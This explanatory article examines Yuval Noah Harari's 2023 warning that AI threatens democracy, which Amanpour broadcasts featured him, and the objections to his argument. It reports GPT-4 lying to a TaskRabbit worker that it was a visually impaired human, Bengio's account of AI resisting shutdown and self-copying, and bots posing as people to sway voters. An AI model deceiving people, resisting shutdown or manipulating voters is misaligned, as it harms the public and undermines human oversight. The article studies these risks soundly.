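# Yuval Noah Harari on Amanpour and his 2023 warning about AI and democracy

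## What Harari said on Amanpour, and when

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and wrote "Sapiens", a history of humankind that has sold millions of copies. In 2023 he became one of the best-known people outside the technology industry to warn about artificial intelligence. In his Economist essay *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, which Econlib dates to 28 April 2023, he described language as the operating system of civilisation and said AI had hacked it. In July, Vanham and Gordon (2023) reported in the Fortune article *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* that he feared AI could kill all democracies, though dictatorships might "manage somehow".

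Christiane Amanpour is CNN's chief international anchor. CNN produces her interview programme as "Amanpour", and American public television shows it as "Amanpour and Company", a version that PBS and the New York station WNET launched with CNN in September 2018, according to PBS (2023). Harari has been her guest several times, but no 2023 broadcast of her interviewing him about AI has come to light. Guest lists from South Carolina's public broadcaster, on SCETV's *Amanpour and Company* page, and from Ideastream (2023) in Ohio together cover parts of every month from April to December 2023 except August. Harari's name appears in them once, on 12 October, five days after the Hamas attack on Israel. In July of that year, Amanpour read a line from his argument about AI to a panel of guests on the programme.

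Generative AI was new to most of Amanpour's viewers. It is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, and the most familiar example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A chatbot writes using a language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The model writes by repeating that prediction, which does not itself check whether a sentence is true. Amanpour showed Hari Sreenivasan, who shares the interviewing with her, an answer that The New York Times had got from a chatbot. Asked about the dangers of the COVID-19 vaccine, the chatbot had answered that the vaccine's makers did not care whether people died. Sreenivasan observed that the sentence was well constructed but false.

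These systems were often in the news in 2023. In March, Google launched Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, and more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. At the start of May, Samsung banned its staff from using chatbots and IBM said it would stop hiring for jobs that AI might fill. A picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread around the world and pushed markets down before people realised it was fake. By July, AI had become the focus of huge public debate "in just a few short months", according to PBS's *Expert Roundtable on the Rise of AI* (2023).

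### The interview of 12 October 2023

Harari joined Amanpour in London, and PBS has published the transcript. AI never comes up in their conversation. Democracy does, towards the end.

Amanpour began by noting that the attack of 7 October fell almost exactly fifty years after the Yom Kippur War, and asked whether that was still the right comparison. Harari replied that Israelis were now talking about the Holocaust and the pogroms, because the attackers had set out to annihilate whole communities rather than hit military targets. His aunt and uncle, aged 89 and 99, lived in one of those communities, Kibbutz Be'eri, and had survived by hiding in their house. He stressed that Hamas had filmed the killings and posted them on social media. He saw this as psychological warfare, meant to create enough hatred to keep the conflict going for generations and to wreck the prospective peace agreement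 between Israel and Saudi Arabia.

She then asked whether people could feel horror at the slaughter and also recognise the right of Palestinians to live in dignity. Harari said that most nations in history have been both victims and perpetrators, sometimes at the same time. He thought people thousands of kilometres away could see this, but that it was psychologically impossible for now for those on the ground. He found hope in eastern Europe, where Poles, Lithuanians and Ukrainians had a history as bloody as that of Serbs, Croats and Bosnians, with massacres and mass deportations in the 1940s. Yet in the early 1990s, while Yugoslavia was at war, the Polish government decided not to reclaim Vilnius or Lviv, both once important Polish cities. Harari said that everybody remembers the Yugoslav wars but nobody remembers the wars that Poland did not fight.

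Amanpour quoted a column Harari had just written for The Washington Post, which asked how the State of Israel had gone "missing in action" on the day of the attack. Harari granted that the army and the intelligence services had failed, but he put the deeper blame on the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He said Netanyahu had for years built a career on dividing the nation. In Harari's account, Netanyahu had attacked state institutions that opposed his policies, spread conspiracy theories and labelled the people who served in those institutions traitors of a "deep state". Harari argued that this had corroded the institutions, so the state was absent when its citizens needed it most. He offered this as a lesson to democracies everywhere, warning that a country that lets itself become so divided may suffer greatly. When Amanpour asked whether Netanyahu could now unite Israelis, Harari said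 the first step was for the prime minister to apologise, as the education minister already had.

In the October broadcast, Harari described how distrust breaks down a democracy. His argument clearly resembles the warning about AI, but in it a politician does the damage, with ordinary speeches and conspiracy theories. That interview is therefore the wrong source to cite for Harari telling Amanpour that AI threatens democracy.

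### Harari's other appearances

Two of Harari's confirmed conversations with Amanpour, one before 2023 and one after, also had other subjects. In November 2022 he talked to her about "Unstoppable Us", his history book for children, and why it matters to correct false narratives early in life. That same month he told her that Israelis had given up on a two-state solution and largely accepted a class system with Jews on top, according to The Jewish Independent's *Israelis have dropped two-state solution for three-class society* (2022). On 21 May 2024 they discussed the war in Gaza and the International Criminal Court warrants for Israeli and Hamas leaders, according to New England Public Media (2024).

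AI was a main topic on 16 September 2024. Harari had published "Nexus", a history of information networks that ends with AI, and he discussed it for 18 minutes in the PBS segment *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). The writer Walter Isaacson interviewed him, and Amanpour only introduced the programme. So even the broadcast most likely to be remembered as "Harari on Amanpour about AI" is not a conversation between them.

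In PBS SoCal's *Yuval Noah Harari on the Future of Humanity*, Amanpour herself interviews Harari about "why the future is closer than we think". The station gives no air date, but its description mentions only "Sapiens" and "Homo Deus", his two early bestsellers, which suggests the interview dates from well before 2023.

### AI on the programme in 2023

The programme discussed AI every few weeks, without Harari. According to PBS, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, came on in March to discuss AI's effect on politics and warfare. The journalist Ezra Klein followed in April. On 2 May Amanpour asked Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, whether he shared the worries that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had just made public, and Leahy answered "Absolutely."

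Sreenivasan interviewed Hinton a week later, on 9 May, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). Journalists call Hinton the godfather of AI for his decades of work on neural networks, the technique behind language models. He had just left Google, and explained that he had no complaint about the company but felt he had to consider its interests whenever he spoke while it was paying him.

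For about fifty years Hinton had assumed that computers would learn better as engineers made them more like brains. He now suspected that they already learned better than brains do, for three reasons. First, a Google chatbot could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. Second, systems such as ChatGPT had roughly a trillion connection strengths, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. The human brain has about 100 trillion, yet ChatGPT stored thousands of times more everyday facts than any person knows. Third, thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool the results by copying their connection strengths at trillions of bits a second, while people have to share what they know in sentences, which carry a few hundred bits. When Sreenivasan mentioned that some people call chatbots a kind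 of autocomplete, Hinton accepted the term but argued that a system has to understand what someone is saying to complete their sentence really well.

His main fear was that such systems would become more intelligent than people and take control. He listed fakes as a separate danger, the one closest to Harari's subject. He said fake videos were so good at manipulating voters that governments had to have them all marked, "otherwise we are going to lose democracy". He wanted the law to treat them like counterfeit money, with ten years in prison for anyone who makes a video with AI and does not label it. He doubted that governments would agree to this, since "some politicians would like to lose democracy". He was more hopeful that they would cooperate to prevent a takeover by machines, because no government wants one, just as neither side in the Cold War wanted a nuclear war. He called it fairly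 clear that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had influenced the Brexit referendum with fake news, but offered no evidence for this on air.

Hinton had not signed the March letter. He thought a pause was unrealistic, given how useful AI would be in medicine, materials and weather forecasting. He asked instead for spending to shift from about 99 percent on making the systems more capable and 1 percent on their dangers to something nearer half and half.

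The programme devoted a full episode to AI on 27 July. GBH (2023), the Boston public broadcaster, lists it at 55 minutes. A search by date can miss the transcript, because PBS has also posted it under 4 September, below a summary of a programme with Barack Obama. Amanpour's panel consisted of Leahy; Nina Schick, who advises companies and governments on AI and wrote a book on deepfakes; Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science; and Priya Lakhani, who runs the education company Century Tech and has advised the British government.

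Leahy said he expected people to lose control of AI unless they changed course. He pointed out that the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted ways a few million years ago, and that one line grew a brain about three times larger and now has the other at its mercy. Schick wanted to separate that "hypothetical scenario" from the reality, in which people decide what to build. Leahy agreed that people could still choose, so the two differed mainly about what would happen by default. Hall was the most sceptical of the four. She heard a lot of scaremongering, suspected a financial bubble and called generative AI "very dumb", a matter of predictive text. Lakhani objected that earlier systems had each done one task, such as playing chess, while the new models could apply what they learned to other tasks. Schick thought it didn't matter whether AI understands anything, because a system that understands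 nothing can still upend the labour market.

During this exchange, Amanpour read out a remark about Joseph Weizenbaum, an early computer scientist who criticised handing decisions to machines. She then quoted Harari, without saying which essay or talk the words came from. He had argued that by mastering language, AI would have all it needs to hold people in a world of illusions like the one in "The Matrix", and that if it needed any shooting done, it could "make humans pull the trigger, just by telling us the right story". Hall answered the Weizenbaum remark, saying "we aren't at that Weizenbaum moment yet". Nobody on the panel took up Harari's claim by name.

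Hall was the one pressing for quick action on elections. The United States and probably Britain would vote in 2024, and she saw disinformation as an immediate threat to the democratic process that should be dealt with before global regulation, which would take longer. Amanpour played two examples, a podcast's joke imitation of Joe Biden's voice and a Republican advertisement depicting an imaginary second Biden term. Leahy said free software could already clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio.

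They disagreed about the remedy. Schick thought trying to detect all AI-made content was hopeless, since most online content would soon contain some, and wanted honest producers to attach a cryptographic record of origin to their work. Lakhani still thought it was worth distinguishing AI work from human work, if only to protect artists and newspapers, and wanted schools to teach children to check sources. Hall liked the technical ideas but did not believe they would be ready before the elections, so the public would have to rely on its own caution and on the news media. Sreenivasan, who spoke to Amanpour after the panel, was pessimistic about the news media. He said about one in four American journalists had lost their jobs or left the profession in fifteen years, and he expected local newsrooms to use AI to cut costs further.

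They disagreed about work along similar lines. Hall expected AI to follow the historical pattern, in which inventions destroy some jobs and create others, and looked forward to a four-day week. Leahy replied that steam engines and computers had each removed one bottleneck and so made other human abilities more valuable, but that humans do a finite number of things, and once machines do all of them more cheaply, the market will favour machines. Schick thought it was time to consider a universal basic income, while Lakhani leaned towards spending on lifelong education.

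Amanpour closed with the story of a woman in San Diego who left her boyfriend within two months of downloading the companion chatbot Replika. Schick expected people to rely on AI assistants much as they rely on their phones. Leahy said people picture killer robots pouring out of a factory when they hear of existential risk, but he expected "very charming manipulation" by systems with endless patience and a good grasp of human emotion. He did not mention Harari, but his remark was the closest anyone came that evening to the Harari line Amanpour had read out, because both describe AI influencing people by talking to them.

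## Harari's argument about language, AI and democracy

The line Amanpour read to her panel closely matches a passage in Harari's talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023). He gave the talk at the Frontiers Forum, a meeting on science and policy in Montreux, Switzerland, on 29 April 2023, according to the forum's video description. The Economist had published an essay by Harari the day before, and the Israeli news site Ynet later republished it in full as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. The essay and the talk share most of their examples and many of their sentences.

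Harari argues that people cooperate in large numbers because they believe the same stories, which consist of language. He says AI can now produce language by itself, without feelings or a body, and can become close enough to people to change their opinions. He sees democracy as a public conversation, which fails if citizens cannot tell people from machines or trust what they hear.

Harari writes that people may soon hold long online discussions about abortion, climate change or the invasion of Ukraine with AIs they take to be human. To take an invented example, an American voter might spend her evenings arguing online about military aid to Ukraine with someone who seems to be a retired teacher from the next state. Her opponent is in fact a language model that someone has set up to turn voters against the aid.

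### Stories, and machines that can write them

Harari held the first part of his argument long before ChatGPT. He explained it at length in July 2023 to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who published the conversation as *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*. Chimpanzees can cooperate in groups of perhaps a hundred, he said, and the archaeological evidence suggests the same of Neanderthals. About 70,000 years ago Homo sapiens began to cooperate in practically unlimited numbers, and the trade network now joins eight billion people, nearly all strangers. Harari attributes this to humans' belief in stories. Nobody could get chimpanzees to fight a war by promising them bananas in chimpanzee heaven, but people have fought wars and built cathedrals because of promises of heaven.

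He thinks money works the same way. Nobody can eat or drink a dollar bill, and more than 90 percent of money exists only as data on computers. It buys a banana because everyone believes it will. People also created human rights, which are not in anyone's DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. The voter and her opponent are arguing about several such shared stories, including a border, a budget and two nations.

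Harari observes that money depends on belief. He also told Fridman that stories explain why Homo sapiens outcompeted the Neanderthals. That is a historical interpretation, which he offered as "my answer", and his argument about AI does not depend on it.

Harari calls language the operating system of civilisation because laws, money, religions and nations all depend on it, much as a computer's programs depend on the basic software that runs them. His claim that AI has hacked this system means that software can now write the kinds of text that hold these institutions together. Hacking a computer means getting into it without permission, so the word also suggests that AI has gained some control over the institutions, which Harari has not yet shown.

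The second step in Harari's argument is that AI can compose text itself, whereas printing presses and radios only spread what people write or say. His example is QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers collected anonymous online messages and interpreted them like scripture. As far as anyone knows, humans wrote all of those messages and bots only helped to spread them. Harari expects that AI may write the sacred texts of some future cult.

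Anyone with a chatbot could see in 2023 that AI produced fluent text. It is less clear how good that text was, and Harari's own wording varies. In the essay he asks what will happen once AI is better than the average person at telling stories, but in Montreux he said its mastery of language already surpassed average human ability. He also expected AI to begin by imitating human culture, so the "completely new culture" he describes is a prediction.

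He connects this with a broader claim that AI is the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself. As Taylor (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, Harari told the CogX festival in London on 12 September that atom bombs could not make decisions and that a human being decided to bomb Hiroshima. He told Fridman that an autonomous weapon, by contrast, can choose whom to kill, and that AI increasingly decides who gets a loan, a mortgage or a job. He concludes that earlier tools gave people power, whereas AI takes it away. In the voter's case, a person chose the goal, but the model selects each argument and its wording.

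Harari's argument does not imply that the software feels anything. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals, and consciousness as the ability to feel things such as pain, love or hate. By these definitions, a computer that wins at chess is intelligent but not conscious.

Harari's third step, which follows from that distinction, is that AI could threaten humanity without becoming conscious or learning to move around the physical world, though science fiction usually assumes it must do both first. In April 2023 he thought AI was still far from doing either. He saw no evidence that chatbots had feelings, and the date when self-driving cars would dominate the roads kept slipping. But prophets, poets and politicians have always used words to make other people act, so he argued that a machine with a command of language would not need robots. This is the point of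 the line that Amanpour read out. An online audience member asked whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental task, might already exist. Harari thought it very unlikely, and added that AI could threaten the foundations of civilisation without it.

This is the strongest of the five steps because it is a point of logic rather than a forecast. A text can persuade readers regardless of what its author feels, and a voter sees the same words whether or not a person wrote them.

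### From intimacy to the public conversation

Harari calls intimacy the most effective weapon in a political battle. His main evidence is the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in June 2022 that LaMDA, the chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. Google fired him. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong about the chatbot, but is struck that Lemoine risked a lucrative job for it. He asks what else AI could induce people to do if it could influence someone to take that risk.

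Harari told Fridman that chatbots would probably be good at forming relationships because a computer has no emotions and can attend entirely to the person it is talking to, while people are often distracted by their own emotions. Fridman objected that people respect a listener more if he is sometimes moody or inattentive. Harari replied that if psychologists found 17 percent inattention to be good for a conversation, programmers could build exactly that much into an AI.

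Harari argued that social media companies spent a decade fighting over people's attention and that the next fight will be over intimacy, with rival AI systems befriending people to win their votes or sell them products. He said AI could also influence opinion without befriending people, because they may come to rely on a single AI adviser, which he calls an oracle, instead of search engines and newspapers. The companies that control the oracles would then become extremely powerful.

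Some people had already grown attached to chatbots by 2023, but the claim that such attachment will change political opinions on a large scale is a prediction. Lemoine's case supports it only weakly, because he was one man and nobody had set up LaMDA to win him over to a cause.

Suppose a bot posing as a retired teacher asks after a voter's son, remembers the answer, and waits a week before bringing up the cost of the war again. Harari expects the bot to have a good chance of influencing her, because the longer they talk, the more it learns about which messages work. He calls it "utterly pointless" to try to change a bot's declared opinions, so she has no such chance of influencing it.

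Harari writes in the essay that "democracy is a conversation, and conversations rely on language," and he bases his fifth step on this idea. On 6 July 2023, at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, he said more about how that conversation might fail. He said it had become possible for the first time in history to create billions of fake people. Mollman (2023) quotes the speech at length in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots*.

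One danger Harari described was that bots would crowd people out of the public conversation. Older bots reposted what people had written. He argued that if millions or billions of new bots can write posts that are more convincing than human posts and better tailored to each reader, people will completely lose control of that conversation.

The other part was distrust, which he explained by comparing fake people with fake money. A few forged banknotes hurt only those who accept them, but once forgeries are common, shopkeepers have reason to refuse genuine notes too. When the voter finds out that the retired teacher was fake, she will doubt the next stranger who disagrees with her, even though that stranger may be a real person with a good argument.

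Harari described social media as a "small taste" of what was coming. Its algorithms were primitive and only selected among things that people had made, yet he blamed them for increasing polarisation and destabilising democracies. He said in Montreux that Americans could no longer agree on who had won the last election or whether vaccines prevent illness. He cited no research in the talk to show that the algorithms had caused this disagreement.

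The final claim, that democracy will fail, is a prediction, and he makes it with varying confidence. In one sentence of the essay AI "could" destroy people's ability to have meaningful conversations. A paragraph later, being unable to tell whether one is talking to a human or an AI is simply "the end of democracy". Part of the condition may already hold, since two models have passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, according to Sexton (2025), in *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?*

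### The 2024 election and the advantage of dictatorships

Most of these predictions have no date, but one concerns 2024. Harari told his readers to forget about schoolchildren using ChatGPT for their essays, think of that year's American presidential race, and imagine the impact of AI tools that can "mass-produce political content, fake news stories and scriptures for new cults".

Harari's prediction is vague, since he gave no figures and did not say which side would benefit. Researchers can still check his claims that AI would mass-produce political content during the campaign and that this content would have a serious impact. The first claim could be right even if the second is wrong, because a great many posts may change very few votes.

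In Montreux, Harari also saw a chance that the entire advertising industry would collapse "within a very short time" because people would ask the AI oracle what to buy. According to The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI, it is learning to use* (2023), he said in Geneva that in about a year it would probably be almost impossible to be sure whether one was talking to a real person or a deepfake, an AI imitation of someone's face or voice.

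In both the essay and the talk, Harari argues that releasing AI without regulation would make democracies lose ground to authoritarian states. He is answering the objection that more ruthless authoritarian states will overtake democracies that slow AI down. He believes unregulated AI would cause social chaos, which authoritarian regimes could contain more easily than open societies could. In a dictatorship one person dictates and everyone else obeys, so the system does not depend on citizens being able to talk things over. Fake people would therefore damage the conversation between citizens that a democracy needs.

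He adds that a democracy that waits too long may be unable to repair the damage, because citizens have to discuss a law on AI before their representatives can pass it democratically. He said in Montreux that once the public conversation has broken down, regulating AI may still be possible, but perhaps only in an authoritarian or totalitarian way.

On 24 May 2023 Harari told a conference in Montreal that only democracies have the checks and balances to find and correct their mistakes, whereas authoritarian regimes believe in their own infallibility. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023) records the exchange. This is compatible with his view of how dictatorships cope with chaos, since a dictatorship might survive a flood of fake people and still make worse decisions about AI. But Harari is reasoning from general principles, and in the essay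 and the talk he gives no example of a dictatorship that has survived chaos of this kind.

### The remedies

The first regulation Harari proposes is "to make it mandatory for AI to disclose that it is an AI". He does not want to ban bots. He said in Geneva that an AI doctor could be extremely helpful, provided that patients know it is not human. He also thinks each country can adopt the rule by itself, so the European Union or the United States could require disclosure to protect their own public conversation even if authoritarian states refused.

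Harari argues that such a rule would not restrict free speech, because freedom of expression is a human right and bots are not human. He made the same case in a September 2024 essay in The New York Times, which Picciano (2024) reprinted in *Yuval Noah Harari asks*.

Disclosure would have solved the voter's problem, because she would have known from a label on the retired teacher's profile that she was arguing with an AI. It would not have helped Lemoine, who became attached to LaMDA even though he knew it was a machine. Of Harari's proposals, only his call for safety checks before release might address that danger.

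Harari wants powerful AI tools to be tested for short-term and long-term side effects before release, as medicines must be before drug companies can sell them. He proposes an equivalent for AI of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that approves medicines. In Montreux he went further and said that governments must immediately ban the release of further revolutionary AI tools until their makers had made them safe. He said research could continue, and compared an advanced AI system to a dangerous virus, which scientists can study in a laboratory as long as they do not let it out.

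A scientist in the Montreux audience asked how this could work, given that people can train an AI in their basement but cannot build a nuclear reactor there. Harari answered that the most powerful systems still took enormous amounts of computing power and money, so only a few corporations and governments could make them.

Harari wants the delay because he counts European imperialism, Soviet communism and Nazism as failed experiments in how to build an industrial society. They killed enormous numbers of people, and he doubts that humanity would survive failures on that scale with AI. He agrees with the common view that earlier technologies turned out well in the end despite similar fears, but he points to these failures along the way.

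Harari's harshest proposal, made in Geneva, was that people who pass bots off as human should spend 20 years in jail, though perhaps not be executed. Vanham and Gordon describe this as a penalty for AI developers, but in Mollman's fuller quotation it applies both to anyone who fakes people and to anyone who allows fake people on a platform "without taking effective countermeasures". Harari expected that technology companies facing such a sentence would quickly find ways to keep fake people out. He said governments have long had very strict laws against counterfeiting money, and had none against counterfeiting people only because it used to be technically impossible. In Montreal he suggested one countermeasure, requiring people to open social media accounts in person by signing a piece of paper.

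In Geneva, Harari also called for AI developers to invest a minimum amount in safety. At CogX, he called for a tax on major AI investments to fund regulation and the institutions needed to carry it out.

### Where Yoshua Bengio's emphasis differs

Harari joined Yoshua Bengio on stage in Montreal by video and began by joking that he was not a deepfake. Bengio is a computer scientist who founded the research institute Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Both men had signed the March letter asking for a pause.

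Harari and Bengio agreed about the danger of fake people. Bengio warned the audience about "personalized trolls that could convince you to vote in a certain way", and the same day he told reporters that Canada should act immediately against "counterfeiting humans". He called the timeline for a Canadian AI bill, which would not take effect before 2025, "way too slow", according to the Canadian Press report in FIPA's *AI guru Yoshua Bengio says regulation too slow, warns of existential threats*.

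Bengio's greater concern was that people might lose control of future systems. In Montreal, Harari also spoke of an existential risk, but his argument about democracy requires nothing more advanced than the chatbots of 2023. Bengio was concerned with machines as intelligent as people, which he said could take a few years or decades to build. He explained the danger to a United States Senate subcommittee that July, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Developers cannot guarantee that an AI system will pursue a goal as they intended. It may meet the goal only as worded, just as a company can keep to the letter of a contract and violate its spirit. A sufficiently capable system might work out that it cannot reach its goal if someone turns it off, and resist being turned off. Bengio listed manipulating elections among the things that such a system might do, along with committing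 fraud, copying itself to other computers and designing biological weapons.

Bengio also saw a threat to democracy that Harari mentions only in passing. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he explains why he signed the letter, he writes that increasingly powerful tools could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He considers any such concentration a danger to democracy, which means power to the people, and labelling every bot would not remove that danger.

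His remedies are therefore broader than Harari's. He asked the senators to license people and companies with access to highly capable systems, keep a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe. He also wanted a worldwide treaty, with a United Nations agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy.

Bengio's list also includes labels for AI-generated content, to limit AI's influence on people's opinions, and a rule that people must register in person, with identification, for social media and email accounts. His stated reason for the rule was to make it harder for AI systems to take over large numbers of accounts quickly. Harari had proposed much the same rule in Montreal so that citizens would know whom they were talking to.

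## Objections to the argument and Harari's replies

Harari's 2023 argument starts with software's ability to write and ends with the failure of democracy. Most objections concern the steps in between. Harari answered several of them while promoting "Nexus" in 2024, and gave some of those answers on Amanpour on 16 September, in an interview with Walter Isaacson.

### The interview with Walter Isaacson

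Isaacson called "Nexus" rather pessimistic and asked about its theme. According to the transcript from PBS (2024), Harari replied that the book is about why a species clever enough to reach the moon is close to destroying itself. He blames information rather than human nature, which many mythologies blame, because good people who get bad information make bad decisions. He thought Democrats and Republicans might still agree on one thing, that the democratic conversation is breaking down, though each side accuses the other.

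He then rejected what he calls the naive view of information, that more information brings more knowledge and wisdom. He thinks this view is common in Silicon Valley. Harari thinks most information is junk, and that information's main function is to connect people into networks, which fictions do more easily than truth. He explained why at greater length to Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. A truthful account of the Roman Empire, he argued, takes years of studying Latin, Greek and archaeology, while a novelist can write down the first thing that comes to mind. The truth is also complicated and often painful, so it loses to fiction unless universities, courts and newspapers put money and effort into finding it.

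Isaacson asked whether governments should step in. Harari wanted them to ban fake humans. He gave the example of bots generating a lot of traffic for a story on Twitter, which leads a user to assume that many people care about it and join in. He also wanted corporations to be liable for what their algorithms spread, but not for what users write. He had not stressed this proposal in 2023.

The conversation then turned to how algorithms, unlike people, don't need rest, which means that news, markets and politics now run without a break. Harari said that a living thing kept excited all the time eventually collapses, and that this is happening to democracies. This is an analogy rather than evidence, because an electorate doesn't have a nervous system that can be exhausted.

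When Isaacson brought up Gutenberg, Harari called it a myth that printing led straight to modern science. He said that took almost 200 years, during which the bestsellers were religious tracts and witch-hunting manuals and almost nobody read Copernicus. Isaacson objected that printing also spread the Bible and took power from the Catholic Church. Harari agreed that it broke the Church's monopoly, but said that more extreme sects benefited and wars of religion followed. He argued that science needed newspapers and scientific associations that could sort reliable information from the rest. His figure of 200 years depends on when science is thought to have begun to flourish, because Copernicus published his theory less than a century after the Gutenberg Bible.

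Isaacson then asked whether AI would have a will of its own. Harari repeated his distinction between intelligence and consciousness, and told a story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Testers asked it to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from robots. It could not, so it tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a human with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari stressed that nobody had told it to make up that excuse.

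"Nexus" ends with the decisions that "we" will make about AI, and Isaacson asked who "we" are if a few people run the companies. Harari said people should vote for politicians who will rein in the companies, and should reject the idea that a technology can develop in only one way. He said people can use AI in different ways, just as they can use a knife for murder or surgery and have built both dictatorships and democracies with electricity.

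### Institutions consist of more than words

Courts and armies need more than language. A tenant who loses her case moves out because bailiffs will come if she stays. Most employees pay income tax because their employer deducts it, and many people vote as their family does. An AI system could therefore write every law and sermon in a country without controlling any of its institutions.

Harari replies that force depends on persuasion. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that soldiers wield the weapons, but anyone who wants an army must first use ideology or religion to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

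He also thinks AI doesn't need an army of its own, because people are installing it in systems that already have power. He gave Gardels the example of the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who would be weaker than any lion if left alone on the savannah but has more power inside the American legal system than all the lions in the world.

The comparison is good, but it supports part of the objection. The lawyer is powerful because judges and officials act on what she files, and an AI system in a bank likewise has only as much power as the bank gives it. Mastering language is therefore not enough to control an institution, although AI may gain a great deal of power where officials act on its output without checking it.

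Harari discussed one possible case of this, the Israeli army's use of AI to find targets in Gaza. Everyone he had spoken to agreed that AI had made the search much faster and that people did the shooting, but they disagreed about who was in effect giving the orders. Some told him that soldiers bombed what the system selected with very little review, while others said that analysts checked each target thoroughly. He was not sure whom to believe, and thought the practice had probably varied during the war.

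### People are responsible for what AI does

Those who call AI a tool want responsibility to stay with people, such as a politician who circulates a fake recording to deceive voters, or a company that chose the goal of an algorithm that fills people's screens with rage. Talk of machines that make decisions may give them an excuse. Nina Schick came close to this view on Amanpour's panel in July 2023, when she insisted that people decide what to build.

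Harari replies that AI is an agent because it makes decisions, as he had argued in 2023, and because it invents things. In July 2026 he gave El País the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by inventing a new way to play. He gave Isaacson the example of Facebook, whose managers told an algorithm to increase user engagement and did not expect it to do so by spreading hate-filled conspiracy theories.

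These examples show that software can find methods its makers did not foresee. But people set the goal each time, and Facebook's managers could have changed theirs once they saw the results. Harari's position has also shifted. He described an ordinary knife to Isaacson, one that people can use well or badly. Sixteen months later, in Davos, he compared AI to a knife that chooses for itself between salad and murder.

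Harari still blames the technology companies. *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, presents him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. The headline of Abe (2026), *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia*, attributes to him the claim that democracy is irrelevant to the big technology companies. Blaming them is consistent with calling AI an agent, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite he neither ordered nor expected.

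Gardels raised the objection that companies say they could always shut AI down. Harari thought this would work for a single malfunction, but not once hospitals, schools and armies all depend on AI. He compared the companies' claim to oil companies promising a century ago to switch off the Industrial Revolution if it caused too much pollution. He also said that people who think safety mechanisms and regulations will be enough have misunderstood the problem. It is therefore unclear how much he expects from the two regulations he recommended to Isaacson.

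### Misinformation needs an audience

On Econlib, a free-market website, the economist Pierre Lemieux responded to Harari's essay, and some of the best arguments are in the comments. A commenter, MarkW, pointed out that millions of people already produce political content every day for free, and he saw no reason to think AI would write more persuasively than they do.

Lemieux replied that the number of bots matters. If a hundred million bots argued that the QAnon conspiracy theory was true, the claim would come to mind more easily, and people tend to believe what comes to mind easily.

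MarkW answered that "attention is scarce, not text" and asked where so many bots would find readers. He said many publications had closed their comment sections, partly because trolls and simpler bots had overwhelmed them. He also didn't see why people would be more likely to believe a claim because a bot had made it up.

Another reader, Dylan, was more worried about private conversations. He had been playing along with a scammer who pretended to have texted him by mistake, and had read that such scammers may chat for weeks or months to win a victim's trust. A chatbot could do this labour-intensive work, remember everything the victim said and adapt its pitch, and Dylan thought political operators could copy the method. MarkW asked how a bot would get to talk to him, since he does not answer calls from unknown numbers. Dylan said he did not know, but that a fair number of people reply to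 such texts and lose money.

On the same broadcast as Harari's interview, Amanpour spoke to James Rubin, who led the American State Department's work against foreign disinformation. Rubin said the real issue with the Russian broadcaster RT was "not the supply side of this poison, it's the demand side", and he hoped to reduce demand by telling other governments what RT was doing. But he also thought the supply did harm, having said earlier in the interview that information from Moscow and Beijing tended to overwhelm normal political discussion.

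Harari agrees that demand matters, because early printers published what sold. But he thinks supply can also create demand. He told Isaacson that people in medieval Europe cared little about witches and seldom hunted them, and that the craze came later, partly because printers had flooded Europe with manuals. This answers MarkW directly, but it rests on a single historical case in which, by Harari's account, printing was only part of the cause.

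MarkW's argument applies best to bots that post in public, where most of their output may go unread. It applies less well to the AI oracle Harari described in 2023, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice has already given it her attention.

### Regulation gives governments power over speech

Lemieux took Harari's warning seriously but rejected his remedy. He described two races, one to create something like intelligence and the other to educate people so that swindlers and tyrants cannot fool them. He wrote that the future will be bleak if the first race ends before the second. He feared this might be happening, and cited the rise of populist leaders and the Americans who believed there was solid evidence that the 2020 election was stolen.

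Lemieux objected to Harari's proposal for an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. It reminded him of Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, who wrote in 1932 that people would have to foresee and argue for new industries before entering them. Lemieux called the belief that the state would protect people from the robots a "tragic illusion", because the state might turn the robots on people who disobey. He thought the risk would be much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments could all share the technology freely. He also doubted that artificial minds could advance quickly, since the cost of training them was rising faster than their intelligence. AI has since advanced faster than he expected, but his argument about the state does not depend on the pace of progress.

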